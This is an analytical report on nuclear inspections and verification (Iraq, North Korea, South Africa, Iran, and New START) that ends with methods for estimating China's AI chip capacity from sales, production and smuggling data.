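Inspections in Iraq resumed on 27 November 2002, almost four years after the withdrawal, and ended on 17 March 2003, shortly before the invasion. In that time the IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, 27 of them new to its inspectors. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

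When the IAEA returned to Iraq, it began with what it called reconnaissance. It checked that known plants had not restarted, located nuclear material and equipment, and found out where key staff now worked. Then it investigated what Iraq had done over the previous four years. It had a strong baseline because its inspectors had seized documents on the weapons programme in 1991 and spent seven years dismantling the programme.

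The inspectors' return to Iraq also tested the satellite analysis done in their absence. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a January 2003 statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had visited every building that satellite images had shown to be new or altered since 1998, and had found no banned nuclear activity in any of them. The images had correctly shown construction, but inspectors had to go inside the buildings to rule out banned nuclear work.

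Inspectors in Iraq combined visits to suspected sites with wider monitoring. They entered more than 1,600 buildings, mostly without warning, drove about 8,000 km with radiation detectors, and sampled the country's main rivers and canals. The water sampling could detect small amounts of at least some radioactive materials, including the medical isotopes Iraq was allowed to use, which makes the lack of suspicious results more informative. Inspectors also accounted for every critical machine tool they had tagged before 1998.

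Inspectors found it harder to question people than to examine machines. Iraq listed 430 key technical staff, and the IAEA interviewed 17 people under its new powers. The first refused to speak without an Iraqi official present, later ones insisted on a tape recording, and only two spoke privately and unrecorded. Still, the interviews and the list helped the agency establish that less than a third of the old centrifuge group remained at the company that succeeded it.

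By mid-March the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. It had not finished, and estimated that it needed another two to three months of cooperation to give credible assurance. After withdrawing, it continued to study the documents it had collected and again found no evidence of a revival. The Iraq Survey Group, working in Iraq, reached the same conclusion in 2004. Less than four months of inspection had produced a more accurate picture than the American estimate of October 2002.

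UNMOVIC made less progress in its own fields. It supervised the destruction of 72 banned al Samoud-2 missiles and found no mobile biological laboratories, but in its last report before the summer it said that the long list of unresolved issues was no shorter. Iraq claimed that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs built to carry biological agents. UNSCOM had dug up 24 of them and the new excavations accounted for 104 more, leaving 29 unaccounted for. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax.

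The excavation strongly supported Iraq's account of what it had done with most of the bombs. It could not show whether the other 29 had broken into unrecognisable pieces, had never existed or were hidden.

### North Korea, 2007

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007, four and a half years after their expulsion, under a deal between North Korea and five other governments. They confirmed that North Korea had shut down its reactor, separation laboratory and fuel factory, and had no construction under way on two larger reactors. They then installed seals and cameras. The arrangement let them monitor the shutdown but not investigate the programme's history or search for other plants.

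In 2008 North Korea declared a little under 40 kg of separated plutonium and gave American officials about 18,000 pages of operating records. The officials reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the papers. The records might have allowed inspectors to reconstruct plutonium production, but North Korea would not agree in writing to the sampling needed to verify them, and it expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

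Inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm that the old reactor was making no new plutonium. If Lewis and Lair are right that the first hall at Kangson dates from 2003, North Korea also had a centrifuge plant throughout those 21 months, and the inspectors had no right to look for it. An accurate report on the shut-down plants was therefore a poor guide to the whole programme.

### Which factor matters most

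| Case | Time without inspectors | Host cooperation | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | About six years of reactor operation | Access to declared plants; refused two suspected waste sites | Contradicted by samples | Declaration disproved; quantity unknown |
| South Africa, 1991–93 | About 12 years of enrichment | Very high | Plant logs survived; most weapon designs destroyed | Declared stock judged consistent, with a margin |
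| Iraq, 2002–03 | Almost four years | Prompt access, but little volunteered | Good on nuclear work, poor on biological and chemical weapons | No nuclear revival found; other issues open |
| North Korea, 2007 | Four and a half years | Limited to shut-down plants | Given to the United States in 2008, but never fully tested | Shutdown confirmed; wider programme unseen |

How much inspectors learn appears to depend most on the country's cooperation. South Africa went unmonitored the longest, yet inspectors learned more about its past production than about North Korea's in either case. North Korea did not let inspectors go further, although they had the instruments to do so.

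The inspections in Iraq suggest that records also matter in their own right. The nuclear and biological inspectors dealt with the same government after the same absence and worked there for the same four months. Only the nuclear inspectors came close to a conclusion, helped by better records of what Iraq had built and what their predecessors had removed. Records may not explain the whole difference, because nuclear work tends to need larger plants and leave more distinctive traces than biological work.

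Four cases, two of them from one country, are too few to settle the question. The effects of cooperation and records are hard to separate, because a cooperative host tends to keep its records and hand them over. South Africa had also given up its bombs and wanted others to believe it, so it had less reason to obstruct inspectors. Some of the success there may therefore be due to what there was to find rather than to cooperation. In none of the four cases did a host cooperate fully after losing most of its records, which could be the situation in Iran.

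### What a return to Iran would require

Iran would first have to send the IAEA a special report, which its safeguards agreement requires after an incident that may have caused a loss of nuclear material. To be useful, the report would need to state where each container was on 13 June 2025, where it is now, and which containers Iran believes are damaged, buried or destroyed. The IAEA told Iran in November 2025 that the report would let the two sides discuss how inspectors could verify its contents. The agency has also asked for updated design questionnaires because the bombed buildings no longer match the old plans.

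The Isfahan tunnels would be the most urgent place to visit, because they held uranium enriched up to 20% and up to 60%. Inspectors would need to see every connected room to rule out a second store. They would match the containers to the old list, examine the seals and weigh each container. They would also measure the enrichment, because a container of the right weight could hold uranium of a lower grade.

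Inspectors would also need to visit the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025, and would first have to learn exactly where it is. Swabs there could show whether the plant had ever handled uranium. Particles enriched well above 60% would be evidence of undeclared work, though finding none on a few surfaces would be weaker evidence that no such work took place.

Inspecting damaged stores would be slower and more dangerous. Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature, but it reacts with moisture in the air to form toxic hydrogen fluoride and a uranium compound that can settle on dust and rubble. Intact containers under debris could stay there until engineers reach them, provided cameras or seals covered every route to them. The contents of broken containers would be much harder to measure, and some of the uranium might have to remain in the accounts as an estimated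 loss.

The size of that estimate would decide how much assurance a count could give. At 60% enrichment, one significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium:

25 kg ÷ 0.60 = 41.7 kg

Suppose Iran reported that 140 kg of its 440.9 kg was mixed with rubble, and inspectors could measure that portion only to within 30%. The margin of error would be 42 kg, so they could not rule out that someone had removed enough for a bomb, even if they had accounted for everything else perfectly. If only 20 kg was in the rubble, the same 30% error would be only 6 kg and matter much less. Inspectors would also want the enrichment plants' last operating records, because 8 kg of the baseline was a projection they had never checked.

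The IAEA expected to need about six months in all in Iraq, even with prompt access everywhere and no highly enriched uranium left to find. Iran would probably take longer. Grossi's proposed gradual steps might begin with documents and undamaged sites. Iran might find that easier to accept, but it would leave the most dangerous material unchecked for longer. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks.

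### Why the centrifuges may be harder to count

A uranium count starts from a baseline of June 2025, whereas the last good record of centrifuge production dates from February 2021. Inspectors can also test a uranium count against the U-235 balance, but centrifuges have no equivalent. Workshops make new ones out of ordinary industrial materials, and a machine that has never run contains no uranium for a swab to detect. Inspectors would have to work out:

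machines now = machines in February 2021 + machines made since − machines broken − machines destroyed in the attacks

Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them and compare serial numbers with workshop logs. They could also estimate production from purchases of materials, such as the carbon fibre used in rotors. But workshops spoil some parts. If Iran had bought enough fibre for 12,000 rotors (an invented figure) and scrapped between 5% and 20% of them, it could have made between 9,600 and 11,400 usable rotors. The difference of 1,800 centrifuges would fill about 11 cascades of the size Lewis and Lair assumed for North Korea.

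Bombing also makes the number of missing centrifuges uncertain. Inspectors might find crushed machines at Natanz and Fordow but be unable to tell how many had stood there, or whether workers had removed some before the strikes. A state that wanted to hide centrifuges could list them as destroyed.

Camera recordings would help if Iran still has them. While the cameras were still in place, Grossi told the Board that he was losing confidence that the agency could maintain continuity of knowledge, because Iran had not given it access to its equipment, according to the International Crisis Group. Iran had the cameras removed in June 2022, so the recordings could cover at most about 16 of the 52 months between February 2021 and the first attacks. For the rest, inspectors would depend on Iran's own logs, suppliers' records and the memories of the people who built the machines.

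## How verification bodies and treaty partners respond

The IAEA cannot force entry to a building. If a host country keeps inspectors out, the agency can repeat its request, settle for partial access, or report the refusal to governments that can apply more pressure. As a last resort, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The United States and Russia had no such authority above them when inspections under New START stopped, so each dealt with the other directly.

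### What each step can compel

| Step | What it adds to the state's existing duties | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Request for reports or access | Nothing, because the safeguards agreement already requires both | The Director General tells the Board |
| Interim arrangement | Whatever the state agrees to | The arrangement lapses |
| Special inspection | Access or information beyond routine inspections | The Board can declare the access urgent and treat refusal as a breach |
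| Finding that non-diversion cannot be verified | Nothing | The Board may report to the Security Council |
| Finding of non-compliance | A demand to remedy the breach at once | The Board must report to the Council, and can cut IAEA aid or suspend membership rights |
| Referral to the Security Council | Nothing until the Council acts | The Council can order sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member vetoes them |

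A state's legal duties hardly change as the IAEA moves through these steps. The later steps mainly bring in more governments and give them more ways to respond.

The IAEA has rarely asked for a special inspection. It did so in February 1993, when it sought to examine two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. After North Korea refused, the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to honour its agreement but imposed no sanctions, and inspectors never got the access they requested. The agency does not need a special inspection to visit Iran's bombed plants, because Iran has declared them and routine inspection rights cover them. Special inspections would matter more for a site such as Pickaxe Mountain, which Iran has not declared as a nuclear facility.

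The Board can find either that the agency cannot verify non-diversion, which is a statement about what the agency knows, or that the state is in non-compliance, which is a judgement on the state's conduct. A state that lost its uranium records in a fire and helped inspectors to reconstruct them might face the first finding but not the second.

The Security Council has responded very differently to referrals. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). When the Board reported Syria in 2011 for secretly building a reactor, Russia and China opposed action and the Council took none. A referral can also lead a state to restrict inspectors' access. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily since December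 2003, but stopped in February 2006, the month the Board voted to report it.

### From the camera arrangement to non-compliance

In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law that required the government to end the extra monitoring unless other countries eased their sanctions. Grossi flew to Tehran in February 2021, just before the deadline, and agreed a temporary arrangement. Cameras and other instruments at certain sites would keep recording for up to three months. Iran would hold the recordings, hand them over if it obtained sanctions relief, and erase them if it did not.

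The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, and it lapsed in June 2021. That September, Iran let inspectors service the cameras and replace their memory cards, but the cards stayed in Iran. The cameras came down in June 2022, the same week the Board criticised Iran's cooperation over undeclared sites.

The arrangement was a reasonable gamble because the agency had little power to insist on anything better. Iran had signed the Additional Protocol but never ratified it, and had accepted most of the other monitoring only as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. But negotiations to restore the deal failed, and outsiders have still not seen the recordings.

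The IAEA had a stronger legal claim to receive designs of new plants early. It regards modified Code 3.1, which requires this, as a binding part of Iran's safeguards arrangements that Iran cannot drop on its own. In June 2026 the IAEA noted that, among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran was not applying the rule. The agency had reminded Iran of this obligation many times, without result.

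On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations, including Varamin and Turquzabad. The same resolution contained the finding on non-diversion, but the Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving it a pretext. An operation on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the timing does not show that the vote caused the attack. The finding may still have made the attack easier to justify in public.

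Iran's parliament responded to the war by passing a law that suspended cooperation. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. The law made future inspections depend on approval by the Supreme National Security Council.

### The Cairo agreement and the return of sanctions

Grossi and Foreign Minister Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections would resume. It covered every declared facility and all declared nuclear material, and Iran agreed to report on the plants that had been attacked. Grossi called it "an important step in the right direction", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. The agreement set out procedures that took account of Iran's concerns about the attacks while staying within the safeguards agreement, and it gave the IAEA no new legal rights.

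Britain, France and Germany had already begun a separate process in New York on 28 August by triggering the "snapback" clause in Security Council resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal and lifted UN sanctions. Once a party to the deal complained of significant non-performance, the Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically. Russia and China could not use a veto to protect Iran, because blocking a resolution would only help the sanctions return.

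The resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members opposed it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. It needed nine votes in favour, so no veto was needed to defeat it. China and Russia then proposed extending the talks until 18 April 2026, but Middle East Eye reports that nine members voted against that too.

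Sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* gives 28 September, because the deadline fell in the evening in New York, already the next day in Europe. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals with Iran. They also require Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work, and require the IAEA to verify the suspension.

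Pezeshkian said that Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but suspend the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, demanding information about Iran's uranium and the bombed sites, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The same day, Iran told Grossi that the agreement was terminated.

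Iran responded to criticism from the IAEA Board by reducing access or cooperation in 2006, 2022 and 2025, which gives some support to the argument critics could make that the Board's pressure destroyed a route back to inspections. But the Cairo agreement had achieved little by the time it ended. Eight days earlier, the agency reported that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement, as the Arms Control Association notes. Inspectors continued to visit some undamaged sites that winter without it. They had gained no access to the bombed plants before the Board's vote, though the vote may have ended the prospect of it.

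### The referral of September 2026

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, requires the Board to report non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, but sets no deadline. According to the UK government (2026), the Board postponed the report in June 2025 to give Iran time to change course, postponed it again in September, and chose not to make it in November.

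In June 2026 the IAEA Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance during the previous year, and said it was ready to decide the timing and content of the report. The Arms Control Association dates the non-compliance finding to that month, but the resolution published by the IAEA only refers back to the finding made in 2025. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran.

| Date | Main decision | For | Against | Abstained |
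|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded information on uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Urged Iran to remedy its non-compliance | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The same 35 states sat on the Board for the last three votes, so the sponsors' net gain of four votes came from states that had previously abstained. Russia, China and Niger opposed the referral. One member could not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

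The resolution asked Grossi to send the Security Council its own text, two earlier resolutions and his latest report, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The non-compliance finding predates the war and concerns uranium traces at undeclared sites (Al-Monitor, 2026). The dispute over what happened to the highly enriched uranium came later, although it now worries the Board more. Iran could therefore fully account for that uranium and still be in non-compliance over the traces.

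The Security Council has since met but has not helped inspectors to return. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of a UN panel of experts on the Iran sanctions for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The snapback had authorised the panel a year earlier, but Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the Council never approved its members. China and Russia had rejected eight candidates, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

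The Council committee that should oversee the sanctions also cannot work, because its members have not agreed on a chair. A week before the veto, Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the American envoy planned to discuss other options with partners. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that replaced the panel on North Korea.

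On 1 October the General Assembly debated the veto, as it must after every Security Council veto. China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The European Union argued that the Council needed a panel more than ever. The Assembly can make a permanent member explain its veto in public but cannot override the veto.

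The Council met on 27 October to discuss the Iranian programme. Russia and China voted against holding the discussion, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), but it went ahead because procedural votes cannot be vetoed. Grossi asked Iran to grant access without further delay. Observers regarded the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By the Board's meeting in mid-November, the Council had taken no new measures in response to the referral.

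### Can a state suspend inspections during a war?

The four governments behind the referral argue that war does not release Iran from its duties. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they acknowledge that safety concerns have affected inspections, but add that, according to the IAEA, no current technical or nuclear safety reason prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged plants. They say the referral completes a step that the Statute has required since June 2025.

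The four governments also worry that if a state could suspend inspections whenever it faced a military threat, the system might fail when other governments most needed information. A state with a secret weapons programme would have an obvious reason to claim such a threat. The four governments' position avoids that danger, but it means asking Iran to admit inspectors while it is at war with the United States, one of the resolution's sponsors.

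Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, set out the opposing case on the day of the vote. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), he says Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot perform them while attacks and threats continue. He points out that the IAEA itself first stopped the inspections, for safety reasons, and blames the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge. He also says the United States broke the June 2026 memorandum within weeks by resuming its attacks.

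Najafi relies on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 lets a state suspend a treaty while it temporarily cannot carry it out because an object needed to do so has disappeared or been destroyed. Article 62 allows suspension after a fundamental and unforeseen change in circumstances, if those circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. International courts have interpreted both articles narrowly.

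The argument that inspections are impossible is stronger for a collapsed hall or a site under bombardment than for undamaged buildings or written reports. War did not prevent every inspection in Iran. Inspectors worked at Bushehr during the war, and Iran's nuclear organisation helped arrange the delivery of their equipment. Bushehr is a special case, however, because it runs on Russian fuel and an attack on a working power reactor could spread radiation.

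Iranian leaders have also attached political conditions to inspections. Pezeshkian told an American broadcaster on 24 September that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November the IAEA reported that Iran had ruled out inspections until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). These statements do not flatly contradict Najafi, since a peace agreement might make inspections safer, but they suggest that Iran also wants to bargain over access.

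Najafi also argues that non-compliance requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the IAEA has never reported that Iran diverted any material. This is a fair warning against treating the Board's findings as proof of diversion, but a state can break a safeguards agreement in other ways. The IAEA's glossary includes failing to declare nuclear material and obstructing inspectors among its examples, and the 2025 finding rested on Iran's lack of cooperation.

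Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. They also deny that the UN sanctions returned, because they consider the snapback invalid. They say resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the restrictions ended for good. In December 2025, Russia's representative told the Council that the committee for the 2015 deal no longer existed and that the EU should not brief members on its behalf, according to UN News (2025).

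Iran must still admit inspectors, even though Russia and China reject the snapback of UN sanctions. That duty comes from its 1974 safeguards agreement, which predates the 2015 nuclear deal and does not depend on the sanctions. The dispute does hinder enforcement, because a sanctions committee cannot function when two permanent members of the Security Council deny that the sanctions exist. Few states deny that the IAEA should count Iran's uranium, but Russia and China reject the legal basis for asking it to verify whether Iran has suspended enrichment.

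Since the referral, the IAEA has looked for a compromise without conceding that Iran may suspend its obligations. The November report proposed gradual steps and acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At the Board meeting that followed, the four sponsors again pressed Iran for access to the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

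### Spying and targeting

Iran also objects that inspectors' findings could guide further attacks. Its enemies knew where the main enrichment plants were before June 2025, but now they would want to know which equipment survived, which containers are intact and whether anyone has moved them. The special report that the IAEA wants would contain much of that information.

The American reward of up to $20 million, which Iran cited in its November letter, adds the risk that an individual employee might sell information even if the agency itself behaved properly. The offer does not show that any inspector has spied.

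The IAEA's answer to such fears is its duty of confidentiality. Article 5 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect secrets it learns during inspections. It must not publish them or pass them to other states, and only staff who need them for their work may see them. Iran can also reject individual inspectors, as it did over the Fordow design papers.

These rules protect detailed plans better than they protect the main findings. Article 5 lets the agency give the Board the information it needs to judge whether Iran is complying. In November 2025 the Board asked for regular reports on the uranium's locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels, and on Iran's stock of centrifuges. The United States sits on the Board, and Israel is an IAEA member. Some of what inspectors found could therefore reach governments that had bombed the sites,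 even without a leak.

An attacker would learn very little new from an IAEA report that named Isfahan, but might learn a lot from one that named a tunnel. The agency could give the Board total quantities and keep exact locations within the inspection team. Governments would then have to trust the agency's judgement on details they could not check. Iran would have to trust that those details stayed secret, which is difficult after two rounds of attacks.

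The experience of inspections in Iraq gives grounds for the fear that they will be used for spying. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and it accepted help from American intelligence because Iraq was hiding weapons from it. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US agencies had also used the inspections for their own spying. That March, The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The devices intercepted Iraqi military communications, apparently without UNSCOM's leaders knowing.

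The British and American air strikes of December 1998 also hit forces that protected Saddam Hussein, which strengthened suspicions that inspections had helped to choose targets. It is not publicly known how much UNSCOM information, if any, contributed to that choice. But once a government has used inspectors as cover for spying, the next country to be inspected has reason to doubt the promises of later inspectors, even those from a different organisation.

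When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in 1999, it made the inspectors UN employees, which reduced their dependence on the governments that had supplied UNSCOM's staff. UNMOVIC still received foreign intelligence, but its head, Hans Blix, insisted that inspectors should not pass information back to governments. The IAEA's inspectors are also international civil servants, so the Iraqi case is a better argument for keeping inspectors strictly separate from national spies than for excluding inspectors.

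Keeping inspectors out also creates security risks for Iran. If its enemies do not know where the uranium is, they may assume Iran is preparing to use it, and they may attack suspected sites. Inspectors could reduce that fear by finding the material intact, but their report might also help an attacker find it. Iran may therefore refuse inspections in a sincere attempt to protect its sites and still put itself in greater danger.

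### New START: inspections lost on both sides

The New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each country could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. They also exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when missiles or launchers moved or changed status. Each had its own satellites and experts, so neither needed an outside body to draw conclusions.

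Governments can count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, so the two governments used inspections to count those. The host declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it so that they could count the covered objects inside. Each count checked only one missile, but the host could not know beforehand which one.

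Suppose that 10% of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, and that inspectors examined ten missiles a year at random. Their chance of choosing at least one overloaded missile would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

After the inspection visits stopped in March 2020, the United States could no longer open a missile to check what Russia had declared about it. Russia continued its declarations, so the United States still knew what Russia claimed about each missile.

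In February 2021, during the pandemic pause in inspections, the two governments extended the treaty to 5 February 2026. When the United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia exempted its bases from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace prevented its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could still reach American bases. In November, Russia also postponed a meeting of the commission meant to settle such disputes.

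In its yearly report to Congress in January 2023, the State Department found Russia in non-compliance for refusing inspections and failing to hold the commission meeting, but did not find that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit. Like the Board in its findings on Iran, the department distinguished between obstructing verification and secretly breaking the main promise.

President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. Russia stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded with countermeasures, which are reversible steps that would normally breach an agreement but are lawful in response to the other side's breach. It withheld its detailed data that spring. In June it also stopped most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing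 technical data from missile tests.

The countermeasures penalised Russia by withholding weapons data, which the IAEA cannot do to Iran because it has no such data of its own. They did not bring Russia back to the treaty, and they left both governments knowing less about each other, although each continued to give advance notice of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Because the total was so close, the State Department could not determine in its report for 2022 that Russia had stayed within the limit all year. In its report for 2023, the department judged that Russia had probably not exceeded the limit. In its report for 2024, it thought that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, but was probably back below it by the end.

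The report for 2024 expressed high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. This is plausible, because adding hundreds of warheads would require repeated work at missile bases and movements from storage sites, giving satellites and other intelligence many chances to detect it. A few extra warheads, however, could go unnoticed. If 50 missiles each carried one more warhead than declared, the total would rise by about 3% of the limit, with no change in the number of missiles visible from space.

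The small excess reported for 2024 is also weak evidence of deliberate cheating. A country with 1,549 declared warheads could briefly exceed the limit while swapping missiles during maintenance. Inspections and new data would have helped distinguish a brief overlap from a lasting increase. Without them, the department could only give a range around a number already close to the limit.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed no agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a new treaty instead. Later that month Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

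That promise has no inspections or data exchange to support it. By the time the treaty expired, American inspectors had not counted the warheads on a Russian missile for almost six years, and Russia's last full declaration was more than three years old. Both countries still have their satellites, but the treaty's bans on interfering with the other side's satellites, and on hiding forces from them in ways that impeded verification, expired too.

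## Estimating a foreign country's AI computing capacity

No inspectorate monitors AI chips, the processors (such as data-centre GPUs) built for the calculations that AI systems need. Analysts estimating a foreign country's compute, its capacity to train and run AI systems, therefore lack even an outdated baseline like the one for Iran's uranium. Instead, they count the chips that companies make and sell, allow for smuggling, and compare the result with the data centres visible in satellite images. Most published estimates concern China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and people on both sides of that policy want to know how many chips China has despite the restrictions.

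Chips vary widely in performance, so analysts convert them into H100 equivalents (H100e). One H100e is about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the peak performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The unit suits some kinds of work better than others. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026, counts them as only 224,000 H100e. But it describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

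### Chips made and sold

Legal imports are the easiest part to count, because Nvidia and its American competitor AMD publish accounts. ChinaTalk estimates that they come to about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Estimates based on sales figures can still be wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and data centres, found that it had in effect counted some of Oracle's chips twice. According to its *Changelog*, the mistake had added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to its worldwide total.

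By the institute's own estimate, that is more than Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make this year. Huawei's output depends largely on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the supply of memory. For 2026 it expects 750,000 chips with slower memory that is easier to get, 430,000 with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 240,000 with new Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with other smuggled memory. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million H100e it expects from Nvidia.

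The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. This confirms Epoch AI's total less strongly than an independent estimate would, because half of that total also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Other estimates are much lower. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a forecast that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. That would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100e if each B300 equals 2.5 H100e, the ratio ChinaTalk uses for the similar B200.

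Analysts agree more closely about 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates 805,000. Analysts can also buy a chip and take it apart without anyone's permission. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which showed that Huawei still depended on foreign parts. The teardown could not show how many chips Huawei had made with those parts.

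### Smuggling cases and customs records

Estimates of smuggling begin with criminal cases and press investigations. In the largest case, American prosecutors indicted three people connected to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Accounts of the indictment differ on the value of the shipments in April and May 2025. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, puts it at $150 million, whereas Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives $510 million.

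Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap resembles what nuclear accountants call "material unaccounted for". The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not check. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

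Customs records provide a separate check, since the importing and exporting countries should record the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers would have reason to mislead Malaysian officials and less reason to mislead Chinese ones, because China does not ban the sale of these chips. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because goods routed through a third country can produce a similar mismatch. Analysts also cannot add the difference to the total from known smuggling cases, because some servers may be counted in both.

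The cases in Epoch AI's list come to about 282,000 H100e. To estimate the true total, analysts have to guess how many of those chips reached China and how much smuggling nobody has discovered:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose 60% of the alleged chips arrived. If investigators detect 80% of all smuggling, the total smuggled is about 210,000 H100 equivalents. If they detect 25%, it is 680,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.7 million. Epoch AI takes 25% as its central guess, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Its model is more detailed than this calculation and treats stronger cases differently from weaker ones.

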